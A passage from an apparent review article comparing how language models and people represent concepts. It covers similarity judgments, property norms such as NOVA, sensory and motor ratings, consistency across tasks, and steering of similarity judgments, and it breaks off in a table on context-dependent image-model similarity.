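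Hong and colleagues could not make that kind of adjustment with only five models. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models, and the larger ones are also mostly newer, with different training data and tuning. Their result therefore shows that the more capable commercial models agreed more with people, but not that size was the cause. The tasks also differ, because rating how emotional a word is (covered in the next section) involves one named quality, while a similarity judgment leaves the model to decide which qualities count.

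### Do pictures help?

The evidence on whether training on images helps is more mixed. Gemini matched more human dimensions than ChatGPT, but training on images did not help the 77 open models and may have slightly hurt them. GPT-4 was also trained on images, and Marjieh and colleagues expected any benefit to appear in colour. Its correlation with people's judgments was higher than the average of the two older models by 0.15 for colour, but also by 0.16 for both pitch and taste.

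A possible explanation is that seeing pictures during the task helps a model match people more than having been trained on them. Gemini was given the same photographs as the human participants, while the multimodal models in the 77-model study were given the names of objects. Ogg and colleagues' results don't fully fit this explanation, because GPT-4o agreed with people more when it relied on text than on images. But their study used ratings on a scale, and GPT-4-Vision's table of ratings for pictures was very sparse, which suggests that it gave many pairs much the same score. Odd-one-out choices avoid that problem. Studdiford and colleagues' sample included only a few multimodal models, so the negative coefficient is weak evidence that multimodal training reduces agreement with people.

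### Concepts from definitions alone

A model that reads "bow" has to guess which concept the word stands for. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving the model a definition and having it supply the word. The prompt contains a few definitions with their words, then a new definition such as "Earth's natural satellite", which the model should complete with "moon". The model's activations at that point serve as its representation of the concept.

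Xu and colleagues mainly used LLaMA3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters that Meta trained on text. Given a definition from THINGS, it produced exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one example in the prompt and 89.5% of the time with 24. To check whether the model was just copying, they paired a definition with a wrong label, such as a random string, and then asked about the same definition. The model repeated the wrong label when that was the only example, but shifted to the right word as they added correct examples of other concepts. It evidently inferred from the examples what kind of answer the task required.

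The model's arrangement of concepts was also stable. Its similarity table after 120 examples had a correlation of 0.80 with its table after one example and 0.97 with its table after 24, although the examples varied. The model seems to have one underlying arrangement of the THINGS concepts, which a few examples are enough to reveal.

That arrangement resembles people's. The table shows how well the activations predicted human judgments, compared with fastText and with sense vectors, which give each meaning of a word its own list of numbers. SimLex-999 is a set of similarity ratings for 999 word pairs. It was designed to separate similarity from association, so coffee and cup, which are associated but not similar, should score low.

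| | SimLex-999 correlation | THINGS odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.46 | 43.5% |
| Sense vectors | 0.51 | 49.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B, from definitions | 0.78 | 52.4% |

On THINGS, LLaMA3-70B is 56% of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling, and fastText is 30%. Sense vectors reach 48%, so separating the meanings of a word may account for much of the gain over fastText. LLaMA3-70B was given only definitions, while people judged photographs, yet it scores almost as high as the best image model in the previous section's table did on raw activations. Xu and colleagues conclude that critical aspects of human concepts can be learned from language prediction. The result supports this for a good part of what people use to compare objects, but it doesn't show that text supplies the rest. Some of the shortfall may be in colour, since colour dimensions were missing from ChatGPT.

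### Category boundaries and typical members

People see some members of a category as more typical than others. They rate a robin, for example, as a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models capture both the boundaries of categories and these differences in typicality. They digitized data from three studies from the 1970s, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and tested more than 40 models.

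One test of category boundaries used k-means to divide each model's embeddings into a chosen number of groups, so that each item was near the centre of its group. Adjusted mutual information measured how well these groups matched the human categories, with 0 meaning no more overlap than chance would produce and 1 meaning identical groupings. The average was about 0.45 for the embeddings at the models' input and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which equalled or beat models a hundred times larger. Two even older methods of the same type as fastText also came close to the large models. Simple statistics about which words occur together apparently provide much of the information needed to separate categories such as birds and furniture.

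Agreement about typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues correlated people's typicality ratings with scores from the models' embeddings and found correlations below 0.2 for most models. Such a model would group robins and penguins with birds but would hardly reflect that people consider robins more typical.

The low correlation is weak evidence that the model as a whole fails to distinguish typical members of a category from less typical ones. The main comparison used the input embeddings, which represent each word before the model has processed it, and the boundary scores show that later layers are more like people. The test also inferred typicality from distances in the embedding, without prompting the model to say which bird is more typical.

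### Compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues explain the difference between boundaries and typicality as a trade-off. A category saves effort because it lets us treat many things alike, but it also hides how they differ. They measure both effects with one score, where lower is better:

L = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category provides about which item it is:

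complexity = log₂N − (1/N) Σ n log₂n

N is the number of items and n is the size of each category. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and β is the weight given to spread.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model places eight animals on a line according to how much they live in water: robin 1, sparrow 1, owl 2, penguin 8, trout 10, cod 10, herring 11 and shark 13. Identifying one of eight animals takes 3 bits. If the animals are grouped into four birds and four fish, identifying one within its group takes 2 bits, so the complexity is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The birds' centre is at 3 and the fish's centre is at 11. The squared distances of the animals from their group's centre add up to 40, so the spread is 40/8 = 5. The table compares this grouping with three others, for β = 1.

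| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Birds and fish | 1.00 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Penguin moved to the fish | 0.95 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Each animal alone | 3.00 | 0 | 3.0 |

The best grouping of the four puts the penguin with the fish. It has lower complexity and spread than the human categories, so it scores better for any positive β. Shani and colleagues found that people's categories are "inefficient" in this sense, since the models' groupings score better on L. They infer that language models compress aggressively and lose nuance, while people accept some inefficiency to keep distinctions useful for flexible reasoning.

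The method partly explains this finding. K-means looks for groups with little spread, and spread is one of the two terms in L, so k-means groups are likely to score better than categories that people developed for other purposes. The score also measures the meaning a category preserves only by how close its members are in the embedding. People call a penguin a bird because it has feathers, lays eggs and is related to other birds, and knowing this lets them predict things about penguins that they could not predict from the penguin's distance to a trout.

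## Do language models give things the same properties as people do?

Besides similarity judgments, researchers have asked language models to list a concept's properties, check whether a concept has a given property, and rate words on qualities such as smell. Models do well at checking and increasingly well at rating, but the properties they come up with themselves differ a good deal from people's.

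### How shared properties give a similarity score

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, point out that most people list a long neck as a property of giraffes and swans but of few other things. When asked, though, most agree that a duck and a cello have one too. In the invented table below, "listed" means that people name the property themselves, and "if asked" means that they agree it is true only when asked.

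| | has feathers | swims | makes a sound | has a long neck | has strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| swan | listed | if asked | if asked | listed | no |
| duck | listed | listed | listed | if asked | no |
| cello | no | no | listed | if asked | listed |

If every property counts equally, the cosine formula reduces to

similarity = (properties they share) / √(properties of the one × properties of the other)

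If we count only listed properties, the swan has two and the duck has three. They share feathers, so their similarity is 1/√6 = 0.41. The duck and the cello share the sound, which also gives 1/√6 = 0.41, so the duck is as similar to the cello as to the swan. If we add the properties people accept when asked, the swan and the duck share all four of their properties and score 1, while the duck and the cello score 2/√12 = 0.58. The duck is now more similar to the swan than to the cello, but five properties are too few to tell a swan from a duck.

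This score is the same in both directions, so it can't reproduce the asymmetries Tversky found.

### Language models as list writers and checkers

Hansen and Hebart (2022), in *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, had GPT-3 list the properties of all 1,854 THINGS objects. Each prompt began with three example objects and their properties from McRae's human norms. The researchers repeated the procedure 30 times with different examples and weighted each property by how often it appeared. After cleaning, GPT-3's lists had 102 properties per object, compared with 13 in McRae's norms and 36 in Devereux's.

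The extra properties made little difference to how well the lists predicted human similarity. For the 317 objects in all three sets, similarities from GPT-3's lists correlated at 0.62 with those from the THINGS choices. The correlation was 0.63 for Devereux's norms and 0.56 for McRae's, and the three sets largely explained the same part of people's judgments. Hansen and Hebart warn that GPT-3 may partly have imitated the human examples in its prompt, so its lists may not reflect what it would produce without them.

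Checking is a simpler task, since the model only has to answer true or false. Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers (2023), in *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5*, put 597,670 such questions about 295 animals and man-made objects to Flan-T5 XXL, an open model from Google. They compared the answers with the Leuven norms, in which four people had checked each property, and scored them with a measure called d′:

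d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true properties the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false ones it accepts. The function z converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, and one with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. Flan-T5 had 76% hits, 10% false alarms and a d′ of 2.11.

Some of the model's misses were plain errors, such as answering that a horse does not have eyes. The study also counts the model's answer that a rooster does not lay eggs as a miss, but that answer was right and the human norms were wrong. The human norms also incorrectly record that a dog cannot become dirty.

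The researchers then used both sets of norms to predict which of two words people would find closer in meaning to a third. The human-checked norms did better when both options were close to the third word, and the model-checked norms did better when both were distant. The Leuven raters had never judged whether objects have the properties of animals, or animals the properties of objects, so their norms contain little information about distant pairs. Combining the two sets worked well in both cases.

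People's answers can also correct a model's. Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers (2023), in *Human-Machine Cooperation for Semantic Feature Listing*, report GPT-3 answering that an alligator can suck up dust. Their method learns from human norms which properties tend to occur together. Such a method can reject that answer because an alligator has few other properties of a vacuum cleaner. Their method brought Flan-T5's answers closer to people's, and still helped when the researchers withheld 70% of the human data.

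### NOVA

Suresh and colleagues used a model to check properties on a much larger scale when they built NOVA (Norms Optimized Via AI). Fifty people listed properties for 786 concepts. The researchers merged phrases that meant nearly the same thing and kept a random sample of about 8,200 properties. Pairing every concept with every property gives about 6.4 million pairs, far too many for people to check.

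To choose a model, the researchers had 556 people judge 10,545 of these pairs, with at least five judgments per pair, and kept the 6,122 pairs on which everyone agreed. GPT-4o matched these answers better than any single open model did, but asking it millions of questions would have been expensive. So Flan-T5 answered every question, and GPT-4o rechecked the 534,010 pairs that Flan-T5 had labeled true. This combination matched people's answers better than GPT-4o alone did, with a d′ above 3.

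The average concept had about 20 properties in the human lists and about 700 in NOVA. In the human lists, 78% of the properties applied to only one concept, compared with 5% in NOVA. But 534,010 answers for 786 concepts average 679 per concept, so the published figures are consistent only if GPT-4o rejected very few answers. If the two models wrongly accepted 2% of the false pairs, each concept would gain about 150 wrong properties.

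To see whether the added properties help, the researchers picked 1,424 triplets on which NOVA and the human lists disagreed. For example, an accordion is closer to a flute than to a geyser in NOVA, but closer to the geyser in the human lists. The majority choice of 31 students matched NOVA on 86.2% of these triplets. FastText embeddings predicted the majority choice on 60.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

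NOVA clearly captures similarities that short lists miss, but these percentages are not general accuracy rates. The researchers chose the triplets on which the two sets differed most, so lists with errors such as placing an accordion near a geyser were bound to do badly. Both sets might do well on ordinary triplets. The test also compares model-checked lists with unchecked ones, so it can't show that a model checks properties better than people do. The Leuven comparison did compare human checking with model checking, and the human-checked norms were better for closely related concepts.

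### Can model-completed norms judge a model?

About 97% of the properties in NOVA come from Flan-T5's and GPT-4o's answers. This is not a problem when researchers use NOVA to predict people's choices, because those choices are independent of the models. But using NOVA as the human standard for testing language models would be circular. Suppose GPT-4o accepts 700 properties of a concept and people would reject 100 of them. Scored against NOVA, GPT-4o would be right on all 700, and a model that agreed with people about the 100 would be wrong on them.

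The check against human answers only partly reduces this worry, because it covered pairs on which people were unanimous, and people disagreed on about 40% of the pairs they judged. For contested pairs, NOVA records a model's opinion. Other language models may share that opinion because they learned from similar text, so the error would favour language models in general, not just the two that filled in the norms. A fair test needs properties that people checked themselves, or separate human judgments such as the students' choices.

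### Ratings of emotion, sensation and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings with people's for about 4,442 English words. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who tested LLaMA3-70B on definitions.) They used two sets of human ratings:

- The Glasgow norms, from 829 raters, cover how good or bad a word's meaning is, how exciting it is, how much control it makes people feel, its size, its association with men or women, how concrete it is and how easily people can imagine it.
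- The Lancaster norms, from 3,500 raters, cover six senses, including sensations inside the body, and actions with five parts of the body.

The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The models initially replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly human beings experience each word. They then tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agree with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

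| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison with pairs of people matters because people agree less on some scales than on others. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for how good or bad a word is, 0.76 for touch and 0.64 for how exciting a word is. The correlation for excitement is the lowest of the three, but it is as high as one would expect given how much people disagree about it.

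Xu and colleagues also used RSA, because a single scale can't show how qualities combine. Pasta and roses both smell, but pasta is more like noodles because of its look and taste. They applied RSA to each group of scales separately. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but about 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. The decline from sensory to motor scales therefore isn't general, though every model agreed with people least on scales about the body.

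The main result held when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words are. Most results also held when they repeated some ratings with other human norms, but the Google models' results were less stable. PaLM 2's correlation with people on how good or bad a word is fell from 0.78 to 0.44, and Gemini's on excitement fell from 0.66 to 0.15.

The motor result has a further weakness, because the human raters saw a drawing of the five body parts while the models received a description in words. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which tests language models on the same two sets of norms, leaves out the body-part scales for this reason. Xu and colleagues offer two other explanations for the motor result, that text describes movement less often than sights and that motor knowledge depends more on having a body. Their data can't separate these explanations from the effect of the missing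 drawing.

### The effect of training on pictures

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so a higher score wouldn't show that pictures were responsible, and Xu and colleagues asked whether the gains were largest on scales related to sight.

They measured this relation by each scale's correlation with the visual scale in people's ratings. The correlation is 0.69 for how easily people can imagine a word, but only 0.01 for taste and 0.02 for movements of the torso. This correlation explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of that in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2. Touch also benefited, perhaps because people and models can learn the shape of an object from its appearance.

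This pattern is better evidence than a comparison of overall scores, because a general improvement in GPT-4 would not obviously produce it. Still, each analysis rests on 18 scales and one pair of models, and more or better text about visible things could have had the same effect. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) uses a cleaner design to study how models respond to concrete words. It compares text-only Llama models with versions that Meta built from them by adding a vision component and training on pictures. Both versions receive only text in the comparison.

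### What models list when nobody names the quality

A rating scale tells the model which quality to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) instead asked 21 models for four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and compared their answers with those people gave in an earlier study. A language model sorted each answer into one of four categories: sensation and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and verbal associations.

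The score measures whether a model and people list the same kinds of property for the same words, not how many properties their lists have in common. Suppose 60% of the properties people list for "panic" concern emotion, compared with 5% for "theory". A model scores well if its share of emotional properties is also high for "panic" and low for "theory", even if it lists different emotions. For each category of property, the researchers correlated the model's shares with people's across the words, then averaged the four correlations.

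No model scored above about 0.37, while the estimated score for two groups of people was 0.97. The models listed more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. In a second experiment with 236 other abstract words and different categories, the best model scored about 0.36 and the human figure was 0.91. Size didn't help, as Qwen3 8B, with eight billion parameters, did better than Claude Opus 4.6. On abstract words, the models also agreed with one another much more than with people.

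Scores for 119 concrete words were higher, between 0.29 and 0.53. The gap between models and people is therefore widest for abstract words, although even the best score on concrete words is well below the human score of more than 0.9.

The ceiling may be somewhat too high because it doesn't reflect some differences between the human and model data in the first experiment. The human participants were German speakers, the models worked from English translations, and different coders sorted the two sets of answers. But these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap. When people re-sorted three models' answers by hand, the scores changed by only about 0.01, and the second experiment, which used English data, found much the same.

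Chlapanis and colleagues then asked the same 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named qualities, such as colour, emotion and the sense of one's own movement. The table gives correlations with people on both tasks for four of the models.

| | Listing, abstract words | Rating, all 14 qualities | Rating, sensory | Rating, own movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
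| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The paper gives two human ceilings for the ratings, 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in the appendix, where it explains the calculation. If the second figure is right, the best models have almost no room to improve. The sensory column also suggests that the weakness Xu and colleagues found in models from 2023 has shrunk a lot. Models still have trouble with movement, and larger models in the same family were not reliably better at it.

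Rating tests whether a model can judge how strongly a word relates to a given property, while listing shows which properties it produces first. A model can rate "panic" as strongly related to a racing heart and still list "fear" and "alarm" first. That order could reflect how its concepts are organized, or a habit of answering like a dictionary, which developers encourage when they train models to be helpful. Asking for twenty properties instead of four would help distinguish these explanations. If internal states appeared later in the models' lists, the models would differ from people mainly in what they list first.

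### Can text supply the sensory side of concepts?

In 1990 Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols can have meaning if they connect only to other symbols. Language models have made this a practical question. Xu and colleagues conclude that concepts like people's seem to require considerable sensory and motor experience. Others reply that people have described much of that experience in writing.

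Recent work on word embeddings supports the second view. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers on the 11 Lancaster scales, then used simple regression to predict them from embeddings learned from text alone. The average correlation was 0.62, higher for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. The new ratings correlated at almost exactly the same level with an earlier Chinese set, on the nouns they shared, so text predicted the ratings about as well as other people's ratings did. However, the earlier set has only 664 nouns, and a narrower range of words tends to lower a correlation. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) takes the same approach for more than 34,000 English words.

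Models may match people's taste and smell ratings better than they appear to. Most words have little to do with taste, so most taste ratings are close to zero and the differences between them are largely noise. Taste was the strongest quality for only 70 of the 3,000 Chinese words, and smell for 19.

Regression uses human ratings to find the relevant information in the embeddings, so it doesn't show that the model itself uses it. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tried to bring out such information with a prompt. They gave picture captions to Qwen3 models, which had trained only on text, and told them to imagine seeing the scene before continuing the caption. They averaged the activations over the continuation and used them to find each caption's nearest neighbours. The score was the share of these neighbours that DINOv2, an image model, also found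 for the corresponding picture.

The instruction to see raised agreement with the image model and lowered agreement with an audio model, and an instruction to hear did the opposite. For a caption naming the dish nasi goreng Pattaya, the neighbours without the instruction included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, the model wrote about fried rice and omelette, and the neighbours were other dishes. Adding random visual words to the captions made agreement worse, so the descriptions had to fit the scene. The model evidently had knowledge of how things look, but that knowledge didn't shape its activations until the prompt called for it, which resembles the gap between rating and listing. However, agreement was measured against an image model, and image models don't fully agree with people either.

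Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words. On 1,572 other words, its RSA agreement with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised agreement on English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings cover only the senses, but agreement on the motor scales also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. A version trained on multiple-choice questions about perception improved much less, so the gain depended on training on the rating task.

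Training on 2,358 words probably taught the model to express information it already had on a scale from 0 to 5, rather than how the things named by thousands of other words look and feel. Before training, its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although GPT-4's ratings on that scale had matched individuals' ratings better than those matched one another. GPT-4o-mini also accepts pictures, so a complete lack of visual information seems a poor explanation for the low correlation. This suggests that some reported gaps in sensory knowledge are partly failures to use the scale as people do.

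Better ratings would not end the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what ratings could prove. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model can match people's knowledge by exploiting the experience recorded in text, without being grounded itself. On that view, even a perfect score on the Lancaster scales would show only that the people who wrote the text had bodily experience. Growing evidence suggests that text contains enough information to predict how people rate sights, sounds and textures, with movement the main exception. But no word rating can settle whether a model that has never smelled a flower has the same concept of one as a person does.

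## Does a model show the same concepts when the task changes?

The studies so far have mostly compared models with people on one task at a time. If a system organizes its concepts in one way, different tasks should reveal the same organization. Someone who lists many shared properties for a turtle and a tortoise should also rate the two as similar and match the turtle with the tortoise rather than with a hammer. If a model's answers to these tasks conflict, a high score on one is weak evidence of how it will handle the others.

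Some changes of task, however, should change the answers. A grape is similar to a marble in size but to a melon in kind. We can therefore test a model by changing only the format of the question, which should leave the arrangement of its concepts the same, and by changing what the question is about, which should shift the arrangement as it does for people.

### Three tasks with the same thirty words

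The most direct test of format is the 30-word study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. The researchers took 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as "hammer", "saw", "cobra" and "toad", and estimated how similar people find them from three sources:

- **Property lists.** These came from the Leuven norms, which Dutch speakers in Belgium had produced years earlier.
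- **Anchored triplets.** Eighteen American workers supplied the judgments.
- **Ratings.** Ten other American workers each rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

The researchers then gave GPT-3 the same three tasks. It listed properties five times for each word, which produced 580 different properties, and then answered yes or no for all 17,400 pairs of word and property. The table shows the share of the variation in one task's distances that another task's distances explain, where 1 is a perfect match.

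| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Property lists and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Property lists and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Triplets and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

The human results agreed well across different tasks, languages and countries. GPT-3's answers agreed less, although they all came from one system. Two open models from Google, Flan-T5 XXL and Flan-UL2, also did the triplet and rating tasks and sometimes failed badly. Both answered that a shovel is more like an alligator than a spanner. Flan-UL2 replied "Dangerous" when asked whether a shovel is more like a caiman or a crocodile.

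Comparing each of GPT-3's tasks with each of people's shows where its inconsistency comes from.

| GPT-3's task | People's property lists | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property lists | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's lists and triplets match the human data about as well as the human tasks match one another, so these figures don't support the study's conclusion that GPT-3's triplets aligned poorly with people's judgments. Most of the inconsistency comes from the ratings. GPT-3 may have had no single organization of these words, or it may have had one and used the 1-to-7 scale badly. The human ratings were also averages over ten people, while the study describes no averaging for GPT-3.

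The human scores are easier to reach than they look because the 30 words fall into two very different groups, tools and reptiles. Suppose the centres of the two groups lie 6 units apart on a line, and the words in each group scatter around their centre with a variance of 1. The split then accounts for 9 of the 10 units of total variance. Two tasks that agreed only on the split would have a correlation of 0.9 and a score of 0.81. A score of 0.84 could therefore mean little more than that people separate tools from reptiles in both tasks. The human triplets and ratings showed little structure within the two groups. A test on reptiles alone would better show whether people's finer distinctions stay the same when the task changes.

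### The stable-core argument

The researchers explain the difference between people and models by a stable core of conceptual knowledge. In some models of human memory, this core guides behaviour in many tasks and changes little between them. Language models have no obvious equivalent. They compute a word's activations by mixing in information from the surrounding words, so the wording of the task becomes part of the representation. As a result, "turtle" may have different neighbours in a prompt that asks for properties than in one that asks for a rating. The researchers suggest that this sensitivity to context helps models write natural text but may make them ill-suited to explaining human concepts.

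Giallanza, Campbell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control*, show how a model could keep a stable core of concepts while adapting its behaviour to the task. They trained a small network on the Leuven properties of 350 things. One layer received only the item, another only the task, and a third combined them. Given "mouse" and "what size?", for example, the network had to activate "small" and none of a mouse's other properties.

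The network never received all of an item's properties at once, but its item-only layer still grouped the 350 items into the correct 13 categories. That layer also predicted the majority's choice on 76% of 234 new triplets, about as often as an average participant agreed with the majority. The combined layer rearranged the items to suit the task. Its distances correlated at 0.52 with distances based only on the properties relevant to each task, compared with 0.38 for the item-only layer.

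This shows that a system can learn a general arrangement from piecemeal experience and adjust it as needed. But the designers built in the core by giving one layer no information about the task. The result doesn't show that people have such a layer, or that a language model would need one to learn something equivalent.

### Objections and newer evidence

The 30-word study covered only concrete things. People have seen and handled hammers, and that shared experience may be why their answers are so consistent. The study didn't test whether people's answers about words such as "justice" also agree across tasks. If they agree much less, the stable core may be limited to concrete concepts.

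Another objection is that the models date from 2022 and 2023. Asking some of them to reason step by step before answering brought them closer to people, but only some became more consistent across tasks, and none came close to people's consistency. Newer models use rating scales better, as GPT-4's ratings of colours and sounds showed, so the poor use of scales that most harmed GPT-3's results may now be a smaller problem. Differences between tasks remain, however. The 2026 models in the previous section rated abstract words on named qualities much as people do, but listed different kinds of property from those people listed.

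Other evidence suggests that a model can keep a fairly stable arrangement of concepts. Xu and colleagues had LLaMA3-70B supply words for definitions and found that its similarity table hardly changed after the first couple of dozen examples. They also report that how closely a model matches this arrangement predicts its performance on a range of language and reasoning tasks. But all the prompts in their study had the same format, so the result doesn't show whether the arrangement stays stable when the task changes.

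*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) answers the stable-core argument more directly. It accepts that a concept's representation changes with the context, but reports that the relations among those representations stay consistent. On this account, a concept can be stable even if the network has no fixed version of it. The evidence covers only language models that predict text word by word, and the paper leaves open whether the finding holds across languages. The evidence also concerns the models' internal states, while the 30-word study found inconsistency mainly in answers. A model's internal relations could be consistent even if its ratings don't reflect them.

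The evidence about people also needs a qualification, because it comes from groups. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) compares arrangements of 100 photographs of scenes with arrangements of 100 captions. The group averages for pictures and captions correlated at 0.781, but the correlation between individual participants' tables averaged only 0.161. Averaging removes personal differences and careless placements, so we can't tell how consistent any one person is. The 30-word study has the same limitation, since different people did each task. It would be fairer to compare a model's consistency with that of individuals who had done all three tasks.

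### How far should instructions change similarity?

Giallanza and colleagues give the example of a friend who is moving house. For someone carrying the furniture, the piano goes with the couch, because each takes two people to carry. At a jam session in the new flat, the piano goes with the guitar, and the couch with the little bench. A system that grouped the objects the same way in both situations would be consistent but unlike people.

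In *Context-Sensitive Semantic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Giallanza and Campbell (2024) found that leading language models, like people, reason differently about the same item when the task or the surrounding items change. Fixed embeddings derived from such models were less sensitive to these changes.

*Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) repeats Tversky's test with pairs of countries on eight models. The models' ratings also depended on which country came first, though not all the differences were statistically significant. A model could be reacting to the wording in some arbitrary way, so the effect resembles people's only if ratings are higher when the less prominent country comes first.

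### Judging round things by size or by kind

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, tested whether models shift their judgments as people do when told what to compare. They used 46 roughly spherical things, 25 of them man-made (such as balls) and 21 of them fruits and vegetables. Both groups contain large and small things, so an item's size doesn't reveal its kind. People had judged anchored triplets of these items either by size or by kind. Three open models with 9 to 27 billion parameters did the same task, with 2,500 triplets for each method.

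Steering means changing what a model does without retraining it. The simplest way is to write the instruction in the prompt, such as "in terms of SIZE". Studdiford and colleagues compared this with three methods that change the activations directly:

- **Task vectors.** The researchers show the model some solved triplets, record its activations just before it answers the next one, and insert them while it processes a triplet without examples.
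- **Difference in means.** They subtract the model's average activations on one set of examples from its average on a contrasting set, and use the difference to push the activations in the wanted direction.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** A second network re-describes the activations using a small number of active units, many of which people can interpret. Researchers can then turn up a unit that corresponds to the quality they want.

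Written instructions produced more correct answers than any of the activation methods, for both size and kind. The results for similarity to people were less clear. The table shows unsquared Procrustes correlations between the models' embeddings and people's, so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People's kind judgments** | | | |
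| Prompt names no quality | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Prompt says to judge by kind | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Difference in means, towards kind | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| **People's size judgments** | | | |
| Prompt names no quality | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Prompt says to judge by size | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Without instructions, all three models resembled people judging by kind more than people judging by size. Asking the models to judge by kind helped a little or not at all, perhaps because they already leaned that way. Asking them to judge by size brought only the largest model closer to people's size judgments, and moved Qwen further away. The activation methods did no better. The sparse autoencoder, which the researchers could test only on Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.56 for size, almost the same as the model without steering.

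Part of the gap between size and kind may come from the items. Kind has only two values here, so a model can match people fairly well by sorting the items into two groups, as with the tools and reptiles. Matching the size judgments requires placing 46 items in roughly the right order. People may also not judge purely by size. When Giallanza and colleagues' network was sorting items into categories, size still visibly affected how it arranged them. If kind has a similar effect on people's size judgments, a model that followed the instruction literally could be more accurate but less like people. Studdiford and colleagues' scores can't separate this from mistakes about how big things are.

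The failure of the activation methods is weaker evidence, because their test questions were triplets with no written instruction, while the prompts explained the task. The three models are also small by current standards, and a larger model might follow an instruction about size much better.

### Context in image models

The component that Born and colleagues added to image models, mentioned in the first section, lets the similarity of two pictures depend on a third, the context. With x_i and x_j as the transformed embeddings of the two pictures, the similarity is

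s(i, j | c) = x_i · (A_c x_j)

A_c is a matrix of weights that a small network computes from the embedding of the context picture c. If A_c is the identity matrix, s is an ordinary dot product.

In the earlier example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe, suppose each embedding has one value for "animal" and one for "vehicle". Let the dog be (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If a picture of a deer doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the cart's similarity becomes 1.2 to the dog and 0.4 to the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out.

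The human data come from a task that Roads and Love designed. Each participant saw a query picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six triplets, each made of the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones. They treated the rejected picture as the odd one out and the query as the context. They trained the component on about a million of the original trials and tested it on about 126,000 others. The table gives each model's odd-one-out accuracy.

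| Image model | Unchanged | Fitted to people, no context | Fitted to people, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
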